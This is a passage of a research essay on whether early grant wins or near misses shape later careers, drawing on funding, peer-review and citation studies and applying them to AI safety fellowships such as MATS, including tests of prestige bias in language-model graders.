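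Winners and losers did not differ in how much they later published or how often others cited them, but winners' total research income was 0.6 standard deviations higher, and their income from grants they led was 1.2 higher. Both figures probably overestimate the Matthew effect. The analysis leaves out 45 losers who had won an early-career award from another funder, and those are the losers one would most expect to do well. The paper also doesn't mention subtracting the original award from later income.

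Among women, winners did gain more citations than losers. In interviews, female award holders praised the protected time, mentoring and maternity policies that came with their awards, and 14 of the 24 had taken maternity leave during the award. So a grant may improve the work of some groups even when it has no effect on average.

Jacob and Lefgren studied applications to the US NIH from 1980 to 2000 and found that grants had small effects on output. A standard research grant, worth $1.7 million on average, was associated with about 1.2 extra papers over five years; unsuccessful applicants typically published 14 in that time. A postdoctoral fellowship had a proportionally larger effect, raising five-year output from 4.6 papers to about 5.3 and making a recipient 23% more likely to publish at least five.

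These estimates compare winning a grant with whatever rejected applicants did instead, which was often research funded by someone else. Papers by rejected NIH applicants were just as likely as winners' papers to name at least one funder. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that coauthors and smaller agencies protect scientists against a single rejection. People just out of a PhD have less of this protection, because a fellowship is often their main or only income. Their position is closer to that of someone trying to enter AI safety.

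### Giving out success at random

Narrow winners might still differ from near misses in some way a panel noticed. An experimenter can rule this out by choosing the winners at random. Arnout van de Rijt, who later worked on the Dutch study, did this with three colleagues on four websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes how the experiments worked, and a university press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), gives the results.

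| Website | What the experimenters gave at random | Later success without it | Later success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation to 100 of 200 new projects | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating to some of 305 good reviews | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award to some of 521 highly active editors | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | A dozen signatures to 100 of 200 petitions | 52% | 66% |

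Later success meant receiving at least one more donation, award or signature, or, for the reviews, a "very helpful" rating two weeks later. The advantage lasted, with Kickstarter projects that got the random donation attracting 2.49 further donations on average, compared with 1.11 for the others.

The petition result was the weakest of the four. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later described it as not statistically significant and ran the experiment again in 2016 with 400 nearly identical petitions. This time, the more signatures they gave a petition, the more it attracted from other people.

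Larger gifts did not bring proportionally larger rewards. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects given nothing attracted later donations, compared with 74% of those given 1% of their goal by one donor and 87% of those given 4% by four donors. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. Under multiplicative growth, a lead four times as large would bring four times the gains. Van de Rijt's team concluded that cumulative advantage may not be able to produce extreme inequality unless people also differ in quality or start from unequal positions.

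*Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, an earlier experiment on Wikipedia, suggests one reason random success lasts. Editors who received an award at random had a median output 60% higher than the others over the next 90 days. Of the nineteen editors who stopped contributing, only five had received the award. Twelve recipients later won another award from fellow editors, compared with two people in the control group. An award can therefore keep people working who might otherwise have stopped, much as an early grant keeps scientists applying for funding.

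The experiments show that arbitrary success can lead to further success, but the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a grant competition. Kickstarter donors and petition signers can see what earlier visitors did and risk very little by copying them, whereas a grantmaker reads a proposal and is accountable for a budget.

### Career grants in AI safety

The closest equivalent of the Dutch grant in AI safety is probably the career-transition grant. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes one such programme, which also covers other global catastrophic risks. It pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and time to explore a career change. The programme was once an "early-career funding program", according to Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding*, a page from before the funder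 changed its name. It now accepts people at any career stage.

Applicants to Coefficient Giving send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget, a CV and any academic transcripts. Some also have a brief interview. With so little to read, a reviewer may rely heavily on the CV, where an earlier fellowship or grant is easy to see. But Coefficient Giving also wants its money to make a difference, so it may turn down promising people who have equivalent support elsewhere. An earlier award could therefore help or hurt an application.

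The Dutch and American results suggest that a rejection is most harmful where there are few other funders, as in AI safety. The field's funders also share judgments. For several weeks from May 2026, Coefficient Giving evaluated applications to this programme jointly with BlueDot, so a poor impression during that period may have hurt an applicant's chances of a grant from either.

On the other hand, applying again is fairly easy. A form with 500 words of prose takes far less work than a full scientific proposal, and Coefficient Giving accepts applications all year. If people who narrowly miss a grant in other fields give up because reapplying takes too much work, fewer should give up here. If they give up because they feel unwanted or have run out of savings, a short form won't help much.

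Coefficient Giving's page profiles four past recipients, all now working or studying in the area. One, Bryce Cai, now at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates that moving into AI safety would have taken several months longer without the grant. That is a real benefit, but a much smaller effect than determining whether someone has a career in the field at all. Another, Cecil Abungu, received a first grant in 2020 and a second in late 2021. Either a Matthew effect or sorting could explain the second grant. The funder chose whom to profile, so these four cases cannot show what usually happens to recipients.

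The one broader evaluation covers the Long-Term Future Fund, which raised money from donors interested in reducing long-term risks and made many small grants to individuals, including people working on AI safety. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked the outcomes of 23 grants at least two years later. Eleven projects had gone as well as expected or better, six had fallen short, and six had too little public information to judge. The grants averaged about $35,000, much less than the Dutch award, and some went to projects such as online videos or a community centre in Moscow.

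These were quick searches by one person, who judged the projects and not the grantees' later careers. Sempere noticed that grantees who already had experience in the work they proposed seemed to do much better. That fits sorting, but it also fits cumulative advantage if earlier access gave them that experience.

Sempere looked only at grant recipients. Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Long-Term Future Fund appears to have published a follow-up of rejected applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether their grants change careers. A simple comparison of Coefficient Giving's recipients with its rejected applicants would mislead, because some of the people it rejects already have other funding and may do well for that reason. The grants would then look less useful than they are.

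The Long-Term Future Fund's records may contain a better comparison. *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* reports that in 2023 the fund was short of money and put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants it considered good enough to fund. Applicants just below this temporary cutoff should resemble those just above it. The comparison would be messy, because some people on hold may have received money later and at least one waited months without a reply. It would still be closer to the Dutch design than anything published about AI safety so far.

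The fund is now shutting down. Its managers are stepping back, but according to *Closing the LTFF*, some plan to keep making grants part-time through other funds, so a returning applicant may face the same evaluators there. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a successor with a seed grant of about $1 million that promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why. If those reports cover only funded projects, they will lack data on unfunded ones, as Sempere's data does.

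Even with complete records, the field may be too small to detect any effect but a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the Dutch one (10% against 26%) at the usual 5% significance level, a funder would need to follow about 90 narrow winners and 90 near misses. To detect a 3-point effect like the one Traag and colleagues estimated, from a baseline of 18%, with the same chance and significance level, it would need about 2,700 of each.

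## Does an early near miss make a researcher better?

Researchers who narrowly miss an early grant win less funding later, but their work may not suffer. Rejection might even improve it, if they learn from it or try harder afterward. The main evidence for this idea comes from American biomedical science, and a later study of six other funders gives good reason to doubt it.

### Near misses at the NIH

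Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, the NIH's main research grant. The grant averaged $1.3 million over five years. All the scientists had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years, so they were new to leading projects, though much further into their careers than most applicants to AI safety programmes.

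Wang and colleagues compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses, all within five points of the cutoff. Before the decision, the two groups were alike on all eleven characteristics the researchers checked, including publications, citations and the standing of the applicant's institution.

One near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points, according to the regression discontinuity estimate. "Disappearing" means never again applying for or receiving an NIH grant, so some of these scientists may have continued their research with other funding.

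Among those who stayed, the near misses did better than the narrow winners. The two groups published about the same number of papers, but in the first five years 16.1% of the near misses' papers were hits (in the top 5% by citations for their field and year), compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners'. The gap was similar in the next five years. The near misses did better despite receiving about $290,000 less NIH funding each over the first five years, and Wang and colleagues found no sign that other funders made up the difference. The advantage wasn't confined to citations, as near misses' papers were also more likely to report clinical trials (4.8% against 3.2%).

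These percentages compare papers, and one prolific scientist can contribute dozens. The evidence is weaker when each person counts once. Near misses who stayed had 19% more hits per person over ten years, or about two extra hits each, but the supplement to the preprint gives a p-value of 0.107, so the difference could be due to chance. The regression discontinuity estimate is that a near miss raises the chance of a hit by 6.1 percentage points, which is barely statistically significant.

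Wang and colleagues looked for a cause by checking whether researchers with near misses had turned to more novel research, found more eminent collaborators, changed topic or moved to another institution. None of these explained the gap, even in combination, which left explanations that are hard to observe, such as effort and determination.

Someone who has just been rejected can't know whether they will be among those who stay. If the people who left published no further hits, the 19% advantage would make up for the near misses' extra departures only if at least 78% of narrow winners stayed. If fewer stayed, the near misses as a group would have produced fewer hits than the narrow winners.

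### Could dropout explain the gap?

If the near misses who gave up were mostly the weaker ones, those who stayed would be better on average even if none of them had improved. Wang and colleagues called this the screening hypothesis and tested it in two ways.

They first looked at researchers' records from before the funding decision. In both groups, the people who later left had weaker records than those who stayed. But the near misses who stayed had no better records than the narrow winners who stayed, which suggests that screening had little effect.

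In the other test, which Wang and colleagues call conservative removal, they corrected for the larger share of narrow winners who stayed. They deleted narrow winners until the shares were equal, choosing those with the most papers and fewest hits to raise the remaining winners' hit rate as much as possible. The odds that a near miss's paper was a hit were still 1.17 times the odds for a narrow winner's paper. Without the removal, the ratio had been 1.25 in the first five years and 1.19 in the next five. They concluded that screening might explain part of the gap but not all of it.

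They also considered whether the narrow winners had got worse, perhaps because success made them complacent. They compared the near misses with clear winners, whose scores were 10 to 20 points better than the cutoff. The clear winners had started with better records, with an average of 2.3 earlier hits, compared with 1.7 for the near misses. Over the next ten years, the near misses who stayed performed about as well as the clear winners, even after conservative removal.

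### Collider bias

In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag and colleagues argue that this kind of gap can come from collider bias, a false association that appears when researchers study only people who passed a filter that depends on both things they are comparing. Here the filter is applying again, which depends on whether people won the first time and may also depend on how well their work is going.

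To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses are equally able, and the funding decision has no effect on anyone's work. Over the next few years, 20 people in each group have a good run, in which 30% of their papers are hits. The other 80 have an ordinary run, in which 10% are hits. Everyone publishes the same number of papers, so the hit rate is 14% in both groups.

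Suppose that 60% of narrow winners apply again, however their work is going. Near misses have lost some confidence, so they apply again mainly when their work is going well.

| | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, everyone | 14% | 14% |
| Applied again after a good run | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Applied again after an ordinary run | 48 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
| Hit rate, those who applied again | 14% | 18% |
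| Hit rate after conservative removal | 14.8% | 18% |

The near misses who apply again look four points better than the narrow winners, although rejection didn't improve them. Conservative removal, which here drops ten narrow winners who had ordinary runs, only reduces the gap to 3.2 points. Comparing records from before the decision wouldn't reveal the problem, because the good runs came afterwards. Regression discontinuity doesn't solve it either, because it makes the two groups alike at the time of the decision and the selection happens later.

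Conservative removal fails here because some people would apply again after losing but not after winning. All 20 near misses with a good run came back, but only 12 of the equivalent narrow winners did. The procedure would work if everyone who persists after a rejection would also have persisted after a win, because removing the weakest winners could then only make the remaining winners look better.

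The dispute therefore depends on whether winning a grant makes some strong researchers less likely to apply again. It might over a few years, since they already have money, but this is harder to believe over ten years, because a five-year grant runs out and a laboratory needs another.

Wang and colleagues also partly answer the objection. In their preprint's supplement, they report that the near misses' advantage remained when the comparison included everyone still publishing, whether or not they had stayed in the NIH system. A tendency to reapply only when work is going well cannot explain that result, but the comparison still leaves out people who stopped publishing.

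### The result at six other funders

Traag and colleagues looked for the same advantage in their data. They measured how often others cited a person's papers relative to the average for the same field and year, so an average paper scores 1. Among people who applied again five years later, papers published between the two applications scored 6.35 for the near misses and 3.90 for the narrow winners.

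The pattern appeared again, but only among people who reapplied. When Traag and colleagues included everyone near the cutoff, the two groups' later papers did equally well. The advantage also disappeared at every funder when they used the same ten-year period as Wang and colleagues.

The result also varied by funder and was clear only in Austria. Near misses were also ahead in Luxembourg and at Canada's health research agency, and behind at Canada's social science funder and a health funder in British Columbia, but all four differences were too uncertain to mean much. At the Wellcome Trust in the UK, nobody near the cutoff had applied again. One of the journal's reviewers thought a single funder accounted for the whole effect, and that the paper should have said so more directly.

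There is also weak evidence of self-selection. Among people who applied again, the near misses were already slightly better cited before the first decision (4.79 against 4.24), though this difference could be due to chance.

The replication has its own weaknesses. The funders shared only averages for each person, so Traag and colleagues couldn't count hit papers. They also included only second applications made exactly five or ten years after the first. This probably left small groups near the cutoff, where a real effect would be easy to miss. A reviewer asked to see the ten-year results in full.

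Another explanation from the same reviewer is that many early-career awards require a new line of research, so winners might be cited less for a few years, until other scientists notice the new work. That would fit an advantage for near misses that shows up after five years and is gone after ten. It fits the NIH data less well, because those near misses were still ahead in years six to ten.

Stavropoulou and Viney's British data, which don't depend on who applied again, also show no sign that rejection improves people's work. Rejected applicants' papers received no more citations than those of successful applicants.

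The claim that failure makes researchers stronger therefore rests mainly on the NIH data. Collider bias is a likely explanation for the gap at the other funders. A real benefit remains possible at the NIH, but its size is very uncertain. The higher dropout rate is much better established.

Among people who keep applying, those with an early near miss do at least as good work as those with an early narrow win, even if collider bias explains the whole gap. A panel sees only people who have applied again, so it has no reason to hold an old near miss against an applicant.

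### Returning applicants at MATS

Nobody has published a comparison of narrow winners and near misses in AI safety. The closest data come from people who applied to the MATS fellowship more than once. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 said they had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares them with the rest. Its figures for the last stage cover only the empirical track.

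| | Returning | First-time |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 567 | 1,633 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Reached the last stage | 49% | 31% |
| Ranked, among those at the last stage | 25.9% | 14.6% |
| Average rubric score at the last stage, out of 4 | 2.51 | 2.44 |

These figures show that people MATS has previously rejected can still be viable candidates. They cannot show whether rejection is better for people than acceptance, because they compare previously rejected applicants with first-time applicants, not with people who were accepted earlier.

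In MATS's own data, returning applicants were 1.6 times as likely to reach the last stage of selection, and once there they were 1.8 times as likely to be ranked. The last stage, where mentors make the choice, therefore contributed slightly more to the gap than the earlier stages did, so the data don't support MATS's conclusion that most of the gap comes from the earlier stages.

The difference in rubric scores is too small to explain much of the gap at that stage. Scores do matter there. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 68% of the time. But MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that the share of applicants ranked rises unevenly from 19% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 38% in the highest. An 11-point gap is more than half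 of that rise, and a difference of 0.07 points on a four-point scale is unlikely to produce it. Mentors must have been responding to something the rubric mostly did not measure.

They may have been responding to what returning applicants had learned. A few more months of research can improve an applicant's judgment or sense of which streams suit them, and practice may help with tests and interviews.

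*Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* (Doyle, Baiocchi and Kiernan, 2021) provides evidence that revising a failed application helps. The study followed 11,808 researchers at American medical schools whose first R01 application had failed and who then tried again. Some revised and resubmitted the original proposal, while others sent only new ones. Where a panel had discussed the original, those who resubmitted had about four times the odds of winning an R01 within three years as those who sent only new proposals. Doyle and colleagues matched people with similar scores and backgrounds, but encouraging comments may still have persuaded the strongest applicants to resubmit. The resubmitting group also included people who sent both a revision and a new proposal, so it may have had more attempts.

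NIH applicants have reviewers' comments to work from, but *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* complains that many AI safety organisations send the same rejection letter to everyone, however close they came. Applicants who get such a letter have less to learn from.

Persistence also helps by giving applicants more chances. If someone had an independent 5.7% chance in each round, three attempts would give them a 16% chance of at least one offer. This is a good reason to keep applying, but it doesn't explain why returning applicants did better within a single round.

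Familiarity might explain it, because mentors may remember an applicant from an earlier round or have met them since. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 23 applicants whom one mentor had already trained. Streams ranked 13 of them (57%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at the last stage, although the 23 had slightly lower rubric scores on average. If mentors favoured these applicants only because they knew them, that would be close to a Matthew effect in the strict sense. But the training may have made the applicants better, or the mentor may have spotted ability that the rubric missed. The group is also small, and the mentor ran a separate selection process.

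Self-selection is the explanation that most resembles collider bias. People who came close last time, or whose work has gone well since, have the most reason to apply again, while those who have made no progress may not bother. The same ambiguity exists outside AI safety. After adjusting for age, publications, earlier funding and other characteristics, Stavropoulou and Viney found that repeat applicants to the British early-career schemes had 1.87 times the odds of winning.

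Self-selection and real improvement probably explain much of the gap at MATS, but the data can't show how much each contributes, because MATS asked applicants only whether they had applied before. MATS recommends recording each person's earlier round and result. With comparable scores from both rounds, it could measure how much returning applicants had improved. It could also compare their first scores with those of rejected applicants who never reapplied, to see how strong the self-selection was.

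### What a rejected applicant can infer

When a programme turns down about 94% of applicants, one rejection is weak evidence about ability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that they are a strong candidate, and that strong candidates get in 15% of the time and others 2% of the time, which gives an overall acceptance rate of about 6%. After one rejection, their estimate should fall from 30% to 27%. Five independent rejections from equally selective programmes would lower it to about 17%. In practice the fall should be smaller, because programmes often look at the same CV and references and may repeat one another's mistakes.

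The stage of the rejection also matters. MATS's first screen removes few people, so failing it is a worse sign than going unranked at the last stage, as about three quarters of those who reached it did in summer 2026. Even at the last stage, mentors disagree. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who received interview invitations from twelve mentors and acceptances from five.

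The NIH result gives a rejected applicant little reason for comfort. It concerns people who came within a few points of winning, and someone with a standard rejection letter doesn't know whether they came close. The 15.2% figure also doesn't predict their chances next time, because it describes people who decided it was worth applying again. Someone who has finished a new project since the rejection has more reason to expect a different result than someone who resubmits the same application.

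## How much attention does status bring to the same work?

An applicant who resubmits the same application might get a different answer if they have since won a well-known fellowship or worked with a famous coauthor. That would be a status effect, a difference in how people receive the same work because of who made it. It is the clearest kind of Matthew effect, since the quality of the work hasn't changed.

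To measure a status effect, researchers have to keep the work the same and change either the author's status or what readers know about that status. They have done this mainly in biomedicine, internet engineering, finance and computer science. Applying their results to AI safety assumes that readers in the field respond to an author's name in much the same way.

### Papers written before a prize

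The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American foundation, appoints leading mid-career biomedical scientists as its investigators. They stay at their universities, receive large research budgets and add the institute's name to their affiliation. The money may improve their later work but not the papers they have already published. If those papers attract more citations after the appointment, one likely reason is that readers now see the author differently.

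Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, tested this on 424 scientists appointed between 1984 and 2003. They paired the scientists' earlier papers with papers by people who had won respected early-career prizes but not the appointment. Paired papers appeared in the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors and had gained citations at almost the same rate until the year before the appointment. Under these conditions, they could match only 3,636 of 7,469 papers.

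The effect was small. From the year before the appointment to ten years after it, the winners' papers gained an average of 39.6 citations and their partners 35.7, a difference of 11%. MIT News reports 12% for the published version of the study.

Nearly all of the gain went to the newest papers. Those published in the year before the appointment collected 24 extra citations over ten years, while the papers they were paired with averaged 68. That would move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Papers already two or more years old showed no clear gain.

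Among the newest papers, some gained much more than others.

| Newest papers, split by | Extra citations a year, smaller gain | Extra citations a year, larger gain |
|---|---|---|
| Citation impact of the journal | 1.3 (high impact) | 2.6 (low impact) |
| Novelty of the topic | 0.8 (less novel) | 2.3 (more novel) |
| References to other fields | 0.9 (fewer) | 3.5 (more) |
| Scientist's earlier citations | 0.3 (many) | 2.9 (few) |
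| Scientist's age | 1.6 (older) | 5.2 (younger) |

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that status matters most when readers are unsure how good a paper is, and when its author isn't yet well established. Readers of a new paper on an unfamiliar topic in a minor journal have little besides the author's status to judge it by.

The extra citations may instead reflect the quality of the papers. A paper published in the year before the appointment has at most a year of citations on which to match it, so the matching is weakest for the papers that show the largest effect. The selection committee consisted almost entirely of members of the US National Academy of Sciences, who may have recognised a good new paper before its citations showed it. Their judgment would add most when the topic was novel or the journal obscure. Azoulay and colleagues found that elite authors supplied only about an eighth of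 the extra citations, so the committee wasn't just citing its own choices, but it may still have chosen better papers.

That would make the true effect smaller than 11%. But both the winners and the comparison group were already prominent. An appointment that made an obscure person prominent might have a much larger effect, and these data can't show how much larger.

The study also shows that a looser comparison can easily exaggerate the effect of status. When Azoulay and colleagues matched only the scientists and looked at papers written after the appointment, the winners' papers gained about ten more citations than those of the other scientists. Requiring the two papers to come from the same journal cut that gap by more than a third.

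Extra attention for one scientist may also mean less for others. A later study by Azoulay, Stuart and colleagues found that citation rates fell substantially for papers on topics close to those of the new investigators after the appointment. In a small field where many people work on neighbouring problems, a newcomer could lose readers because someone else won a prize.

### When "et al." hid the names

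The Internet Engineering Task Force is a voluntary organisation that sets technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and an email announces each new one to the members. Between 2000 and 2003, the clerks who wrote these emails often shortened the list of authors to "et al." when they were busy, usually just before a meeting. The full list was still on the first page of the draft.

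Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What’s in a (Missing) Name?*, used this habit to measure what a name was worth. They counted an author as high-status if the person had ever chaired one of the organisation's working groups, a job similar to editing a journal. For drafts that nobody had commissioned, their simplest model implies these publication rates:

| | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
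| Drafts with a chair among the authors | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| Drafts without one | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Drafts announced in busy periods did worse whoever had written them, so it is more useful to compare the chairs' advantage with and without their names visible. Drafts with a chair as an author did 10 points better than others when readers could see the name and 3.4 points better when they couldn't. By this estimate, about two thirds of the chairs' advantage came from the name in the email. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three quarters.

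The size of this effect depends on measuring it in percentage points, because drafts without a chair had only 5.5 points to lose. In proportional terms, the publication rate fell by three quarters for chairs and nine tenths for everyone else when their names were hidden, so there is no sign that chairs lost more. Also, only 127 drafts had a hidden chair. But Simcoe and Waguespack got a similar result when they measured status by the number of documents an author had already published through the organisation, and when they allowed for changes over time.

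The organisation published 47% of the drafts that a working group had effectively commissioned, and hiding a chair's name made no difference. Members were going to read those drafts anyway. Among uncommissioned drafts, those with a chair's name visible were discussed on more mailing lists, which suggests that people used names to decide what to read. Members received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each.

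Relying on names may have been sensible. If members had been more lenient with chairs, the chairs' published work should have been worse than other people's. Simcoe and Waguespack found that patents cited both about as often, and tentatively concluded that names were a fair guide to quality. But even if names were accurate on average, relying on them would still have produced a Matthew effect, because an unknown engineer with an equally good draft would have lost out.

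### One manuscript under different names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ran a more direct test using a finance paper by two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Both worked at the same institute, but Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and showed each one Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

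The cleanest results come from 313 reviewers who agreed to review before they had seen any name.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65% | 25% | 10% |

All the reviewers read the same paper, but showing them Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and showing them Inoua's raised it by 17. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the paper contained new information and that the data supported its conclusions.

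Journals often name the author when they invite reviewers, and this affected who agreed to review. Among people who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted despite Inoua's unfamiliar name were more lenient. As a result, Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained large.

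This is good evidence that an author's name can change a reviewer's verdict, but it comes from one manuscript at one journal. Reviewers may also have inferred different national backgrounds from the two names, so standing might not explain the whole gap. Above all, few differences in standing are as large as this one, so a fellowship on a CV should have a much smaller effect than a Nobel prize.

Experiments of this kind are rare. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that authors usually can't submit a paper to two places at once, and that organisers are reluctant to experiment with decisions that affect people's careers. Existing studies tend to cover a single journal or conference, and some reach incompatible conclusions.

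Andrew Tomkins and two colleagues ran computer science's one well-known trial at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining, where two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not. Reviewers who saw the names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper by a famous author, 1.58 times for one from a top university and 2.10 times for one from a top company. Multiplying the odds by 1.63 would raise a 50% chance of a favourable review to 62%. The figure for companies is the most relevant to AI safety, where companies such as Anthropic run fellowships and supply mentors. Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues later showed that the statistical test behind these figures can indicate bias where there is none, which makes the figures less reliable.

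*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an older trial at a leading economics journal with a similar result. Hiding authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for people at top-ranked institutions. Authors seem to expect this effect. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* reports that when a publisher encouraged anonymous submission at 57 physics journals, the more highly cited first authors were less likely to choose it.

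### What recognition does to later work

Researchers whose existing work gets more attention don't necessarily produce more afterwards. George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, with other leading contenders. The winners published less after the medal than the contenders, partly because they moved into unfamiliar topics.

This is evidence against the simple idea that every success makes the next one easier to produce. It doesn't contradict the findings on citations and reviews, which concern how people treat a given piece of work. Medalists also have little need to prove themselves further, while someone who has just won a first fellowship still needs a job and is unlikely to slow down for the same reason.

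In *And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect*, Contini and Spence (2023) found the opposite pattern in professional ice hockey. To separate the effect of a prize from that of ability, they studied the Stanley Cup, which a whole team wins, including its weaker players. They compared the 74 cup winners in their sample of 427 players with players who had never won, with losing finalists, and with players of similar ability and experience at the time of the win.

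The winners generally got more games and ice time afterwards, and scored more because of it. The simplest of these comparisons is unreliable because players with long careers have more chances to win the cup. The matched comparison partly corrects for this. Coaches also see how well players perform every week, so it is a little surprising that a past title would matter at all. Unless coaches learned something from the title that the statistics missed, recognition seems to have brought opportunity first and better results later. A fellowship could work the same way if its name got someone onto a good project, though hockey is very different from research.

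### How well can AI safety researchers judge one another's ideas?

In these studies, names mattered most when quality was uncertain, when the author was not yet established, and when readers had more work than they could examine. Newcomers to AI safety are by definition not established. Whether the quality of their work is uncertain has now been measured, at least for research proposals.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score 135 proposals written by a language model. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

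Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when researchers reported strong confidence after discussion, which happened in just 65 of the 353 comparisons. When Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear, they estimated agreement at 77%.

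Experienced researchers can often recognise a large difference in quality, but their judgments on most pairs were close to random. If the same is true of fellowship applications, a familiar name could settle many close decisions.

The experiment may overstate the disagreement. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been more alike than proposals from different people. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that this set-up allowed a considered opinion. Six minutes may be realistic for a first look at an application, but mentors also test and interview applicants they are seriously considering.

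Data from the MATS fellowship also suggest that promise is hard to measure. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants for summer 2026 who took a test of research judgment. Their test scores barely correlated with their written application scores (0.03), yet each predicted mentors' rankings modestly and about equally well. The two may measure different abilities, but everyone in the sample had also passed an earlier cut based on the application score, which tends to weaken such a correlation (range restriction).

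A well-known name probably matters more early in selection, when somebody is deciding which applications or papers deserve a closer look. Once a mentor has decided to test an applicant, the mentor will look at the work whatever the name on it, just as a commissioned internet draft gets read whoever wrote it. A well-known name may also affect votes on forum posts, because it can bring the first readers.

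AI-written papers could strengthen this effect. Once anyone can produce a polished paper in an afternoon, readers have more papers to choose from and can infer less about an author from good prose. The results from internet engineering suggest that readers would then rely more on names. This is a prediction, and it could fail if readers also get better tools for checking a paper's claims.

### Do language models favour prestigious names?

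Language models are now among the first readers of some applications, as in the summer 2026 round at MATS. They learned from text in which people associate certain universities with good work, so they may favor applicants from those universities even without a personal motive such as advancing a career or pleasing friends.

Howell and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on ten papers from a leading scientific journal. They gave each paper invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. The model reviewed every combination fifty times, first in the role of an editor and then as a specialist reviewer. It kept no memory of earlier requests, so its previous reviews of a paper could not affect later ones.

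The model rated papers from the less prestigious universities slightly lower for quality, by 1.0% as editor and 0.6% as reviewer. As reviewer, it also rejected them 0.5 percentage points more often, against an average rejection rate of 6.7%, though this difference was barely statistically significant. Adding an author's name and university to an anonymous paper had a larger effect, cutting rejections by 1.7 points. The model apparently favored named authors in general, and those at famous universities most.

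These effects are much smaller than the 42-point gap between Smith and Inoua, but the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Howell and colleagues varied the university rather than the author's personal fame. Their papers had also passed review at a selective journal, so few were borderline cases, where a name is more likely to influence the decision.

A 1% penalty would affect few applicants to a fellowship. It would take 0.025 points off an application score of 2.5 out of 4, which matters only to someone right at the cutoff. The effect could add up if similar graders scored the same person at every programme, because they might all make the same small mistake. With human reviewers who have different prejudices, those prejudices would partly cancel out.

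GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may behave differently. Howell and colleagues cite two wider audits that also found favouritism. In one, models reviewing more than 1,000 economics papers gave higher ratings to authors from elite institutions. The other, which is closer to AI safety because it covered machine-learning papers, found that nine models consistently favoured highly ranked institutions. Some biases that barely showed in those models' stated ratings did show up in the probabilities they gave to each possible rating. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid bias by race and gender but have not given prestige similar attention.

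Models may also be poor at judging the work itself. Baig and colleagues tested a range of recent models on their pairs of proposals. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' confident preferences 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. Grading an applicant's experience against a rubric is probably easier than judging a research idea. But when a grader can't distinguish the better idea, the name may be the most informative thing on the page, as it may be for an uncertain human reader.

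Removing the name doesn't always hide the author. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers from the text alone, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or press coverage. It stopped only after Howell and colleagues rewrote the titles and abstracts. A newcomer's work is unlikely to be in the training data, so in an anonymous review only established authors might still benefit from their names. A fellowship could test its own graders for this kind of bias by submitting the same applications twice, with the universities and previous programmes swapped.

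## What does an established mentor or coauthor add to an early career?

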